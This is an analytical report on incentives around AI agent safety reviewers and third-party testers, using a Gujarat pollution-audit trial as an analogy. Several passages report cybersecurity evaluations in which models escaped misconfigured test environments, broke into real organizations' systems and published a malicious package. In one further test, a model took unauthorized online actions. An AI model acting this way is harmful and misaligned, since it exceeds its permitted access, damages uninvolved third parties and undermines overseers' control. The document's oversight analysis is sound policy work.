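Fewer interruptions help sell an agent. Anthropic advertises a 25% increase in pull requests, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on its site, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, one engineer's agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Longer runs also use more computing, which increases revenue from customers who pay by usage.

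Preventing damage helps sales too. Nuro's engineers hated approval prompts, but turning the checks off was too dangerous for the company to allow, so it needed an agent with some kind of safety layer. A public failure can also lose a vendor money and trust. Replit promised a refund to the customer whose database its agent deleted.

These two forces may not balance. Users notice a false block right away, but they may never notice a harmful action that the reviewer let through, or may blame themselves for it. Complaints will therefore tend to push a vendor toward a more lenient reviewer. A failure damages the vendor's reputation only if people hear about it, so the vendor has a reason to keep failures quiet as well as prevent them.

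Even the customers in Anthropic's own promotional article limit what they leave to auto mode. An engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both were judging how serious a mistake would be, which the vendor can't do for them.

### What the outside firm depends on

A vendor that commissions a test usually pays for it and decides what the tester can see. It may also control what the tester publishes, and it can hire someone else next time. These pressures can lead even an honest tester to agree to a narrower question or describe a serious flaw in milder words. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack but still worried that a harsh report would discourage future invitations.

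Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. Vendors and customers could run a similar comparison by each paying a different firm to test the same version of a reviewer model.

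A tester that also sells software to fix the faults it finds may be tempted to exaggerate them, because a long and alarming list helps it sell more. A buyer can guard against this by asking how many of the faults led to actual harm in the test and whether someone else could reproduce them.

Apollo Research's work on auto mode has a milder version of the problem. Apollo recommended improvements and then tested the strengthened reviewer, so it may have been partly evaluating its own advice. A firm with no part in the improvements would have been more neutral.

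A tester with several clients depends less on any one of them. But if the clients are rival vendors, they may all prefer mild reports, and a mistake by the tester can affect them all.

### Irregular's role in the 2026 incidents

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients and says the company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million.

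In 2026, models from all three clients broke into real organizations' systems during tests in Irregular's environments. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic's prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access on. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into a company's web application.

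The first of these incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the misconfiguration until late July. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so spot checks of the transcripts would probably have missed them. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have exposed the problem sooner.

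OpenAI described a similar case, in which a made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News, which called Irregular an "independent testing company". Under this report's definitions, Irregular's tests for Meta were commissioned, because Meta was a client.

The incidents were failures of containment, and Anthropic accepts that better checks on its own side could have helped. They don't show that Irregular softened any result to please a client. They also don't measure the protections in Claude Code, because Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins, but it doesn't report testing this.

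The incidents show how little the public may learn when a tester fails. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular didn't say how many incidents had occurred, but used words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also objected that Irregular treated the published cases as one underlying issue while describing internet access as a factor in many incidents.

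Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has fixed the problems and added safeguards, and that the required steps to notify affected parties are complete. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Public funding didn't prevent the failure, but The Record reports that the institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and committed to an independent review. Such openness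 may be easier for a government body because it doesn't depend on the vendor for its next contract, but one comparison can't show that this was the reason.

Anthropic's disclosure is also evidence that vendors don't always hide failures. The two affected organizations it had reached hadn't detected the break-ins, so Anthropic might have been able to say nothing. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to speak up, since it would not be the only company with such a problem.

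### When the tester gets a new owner

A firm that is neutral when a customer hires it may not stay neutral. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes software for finding and fixing security flaws in AI applications. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), Promptfoo began as an open-source project in 2024 and grew into a commercial product. The price was undisclosed, and the deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions.

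OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. It plans to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, so that customers can test an agent where they build it. This could lead to much more testing, because many companies would never buy a separate tool.

The purchase also creates a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo would be testing both OpenAI's products and those of its competitors. OpenAI could decide which attacks to add first or how to score a partial failure, and either choice could favor its own agents without anyone falsifying a result. A company that uses Promptfoo to compare Codex with Claude Code should therefore confirm the result with another tool or its own test cases.

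OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version, which gives outsiders some protection. They can read its tests and could continue the project themselves if OpenAI let it decline, but they can't inspect the parts that OpenAI adds only to Frontier.

Larger security companies are buying start-ups too. SecurityWeek counted 13 acquisitions involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to Kovacs, an editor there. They were only 3% of the 426 deals it tracked, and the count doesn't show how many involved agent security. SecurityWeek has also reported that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, planned to buy Koi for about $400 million.

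A security company doesn't usually sell its own coding agent, so it has less reason than OpenAI to favor one. But it has other products to sell, and a testing start-up it buys may begin to recommend them. It may also work for the vendors, as CrowdStrike did when it advised OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Customers who pay for neutrality can ask for a contract that lets them leave if the tester's owner changes.

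### Competing with a free reviewer

Selling a neutral reviewer became harder on 7 August 2026, when Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra text that auto mode's reviewer processes. It planned to do the same for its remaining customers. A company selling a competing reviewer has to pay for model calls and pass that cost on to customers, who also have to install the reviewer and send it data.

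Suppose a team expects its agents to attempt 10 dangerous actions a year, each of which would cost $5,000 if it went through. These numbers are invented, but they show how a free reviewer changes what a neutral one is worth. If both miss 17% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did at launch, the value of the neutral reviewer depends on what the team already has:

| What the team already has | Additional actions the neutral reviewer stops | Yearly value |
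|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 8.3 | $41,500 |
| A free reviewer whose errors are independent of the neutral one's | 1.4 | About $7,100 |
| A free reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the neutral one's | 0.7 | About $3,500 |

The neutral reviewer is equally good in every row, but the free one already catches most of the dangerous actions. The neutral reviewer's seller can charge only for catching those that the free one misses, less the cost of any extra false blocks. Independence greatly affects that smaller sum, but a buyer can't measure the effect without testing both reviewers on the same cases.

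Bundling can even displace a tool that a customer is building for itself. An engineer at Nuro was developing a system that sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Vorwerck reports that the engineer shelved the system when Anthropic released auto mode. That saved Nuro work, but the company now relies on Anthropic for a judgment it had started to make itself.

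Free review has a safety benefit, because customers no longer have a financial reason to turn it off. But Anthropic now pays for every check, which gives it a reason to use a cheaper model or a shorter review. Customers on these plans can't tell from their bills whether it has done so, and would need to watch for changes in the error rates.

Neutral firms have a better chance when they do something the vendor's reviewer can't. A company that uses agents from several vendors might pay for one set of rules and logs that covers them all. Gusto, for instance, sends traffic between its agents and their added tools through a separate proxy that restricts the tools and inspects prompts. Testing is also harder to replace than blocking, because a vendor can't provide an outsider's opinion of its own product, even if it includes a free test.

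### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing who chooses and pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. By the time of the study, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

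The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system, while the rest kept the old one:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
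| Re-checks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The higher fee mattered because an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the old price, many auditors couldn't have afforded to take all the measurements. The re-checkers came from a class of auditor that never audited these plants, so they weren't competing for work with the auditors they checked.

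Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineering colleges re-measure some of the plants under the old system to check its accuracy. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

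Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings, across all pollutants, as within the limit. The reform lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from firms that were already more honest joining the reform.

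The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

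Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomized its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. With re-checks alone, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without re-checks might just increase the auditor's profit from the same false report.

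They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant. The new rules also included a fixed fee and re-checks, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

### How far the result carries over to AI

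The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can change their reports. Like many AI testers, auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited, and the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But the trial doesn't justify expecting an 80% improvement in AI testing. Auditors in Gujarat were apparently inventing measurements, and there is no public evidence that the firms that tested auto mode or Auto-review did anything comparable.

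Gujarat's regulator could also force a plant to have an audit and cut off its electricity if it broke the rules. AI vendors mostly invite their testers, so a vendor that objects to being assigned one can decline the test unless a law or a large customer requires it. 3ie attributes the reform's adoption partly to unusual local conditions, including court supervision, active citizens and broad agreement that the old system had failed, an agreement the AI industry has not yet reached about its own system.

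Measuring pollution is also more standardized than testing a reviewer model. Two honest auditors who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but honest testers of auto mode have reported very different failure rates because they used different cases. Others can re-check an AI tester's result only if testers agree on what counts as a dangerous action and the vendor keeps the tested version available.

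Once they have done that, re-checking could be easier than in Gujarat, because a second firm could rerun the original cases within hours instead of waiting for another factory visit. Small differences in the results would be normal, since auto mode doesn't always make the same decision on identical inputs, but much larger ones would need an explanation.

The supply of qualified testers is another limit. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and their work was fairly routine. Far fewer firms can test frontier AI systems, and they need time to learn how each product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments might be better where auditors have to learn a lot about each client.

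### Remedies and the objections to them

Vendors could each contribute a share of their revenue to a fund that pays for the tests, so that a tester's income wouldn't depend on a vendor's opinion of it. But a voluntary fund with a few large contributors would still depend on keeping them happy. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but somebody would have to set the testers' fees. If the fees are too low, testers will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat. The trial there didn't test a levy, since its pool came from money raised for the study.

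If a third party assigned testers at random, vendors couldn't shop for a lenient one. But with only a handful of qualified firms, the draw might often select one that already works for the vendor or its main rival. The vendor also has a legitimate reason to refuse a tester with poor security, as the misconfiguration at Irregular shows, but it could use that power to reject a strict tester. It would be safer for the third party to approve firms' security in advance and then choose at random among those without a conflict of interest.

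A contract could stop a vendor from suppressing a bad result by giving the tester the right to publish its main figures, whatever they are. But a tester that wants more work from the vendor may still hesitate to publish, and vendors may respond by allowing less access or commissioning fewer tests. Publication rights would therefore work better with pooled funding or assignment than alone.

Making testers legally liable for harm caused by a negligent report would give them a financial reason to be careful. But it would be difficult to prove that the report caused the harm, because a customer might have changed the settings or the vendor might have replaced the reviewer model after the test. Small firms might leave the market because they couldn't afford to pay damages, and the remaining ones might write reports so cautious that buyers learn little from them.

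Liability for damage during a test is simpler in principle, because the victims never agreed to take part. A court might still have to divide the blame, since Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have taken steps to prevent the incidents. The Record notes that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, though it is unclear whether any authority has opened an investigation.

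An insurer that covers damage by agents loses money when it underestimates the danger, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. It could, for example, charge less to companies that keep the sandbox on. This incentive extends only to losses the policy covers, and an insurer can protect itself with exclusions or a higher price instead of making the agent safer. It may also have a conflict of interest if it sells both the policy and the certificate a customer needs to buy that policy.

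Shared software makes the risk especially hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 insured companies each have a 1% chance of a serious loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and set aside money for a few more. But if all the companies use the same reviewer model, one faulty update could lead to hundreds of claims at once. The average might still be 10 claims a year, but hundreds in one year could bankrupt an insurer that had set aside money for only a few more than 10.
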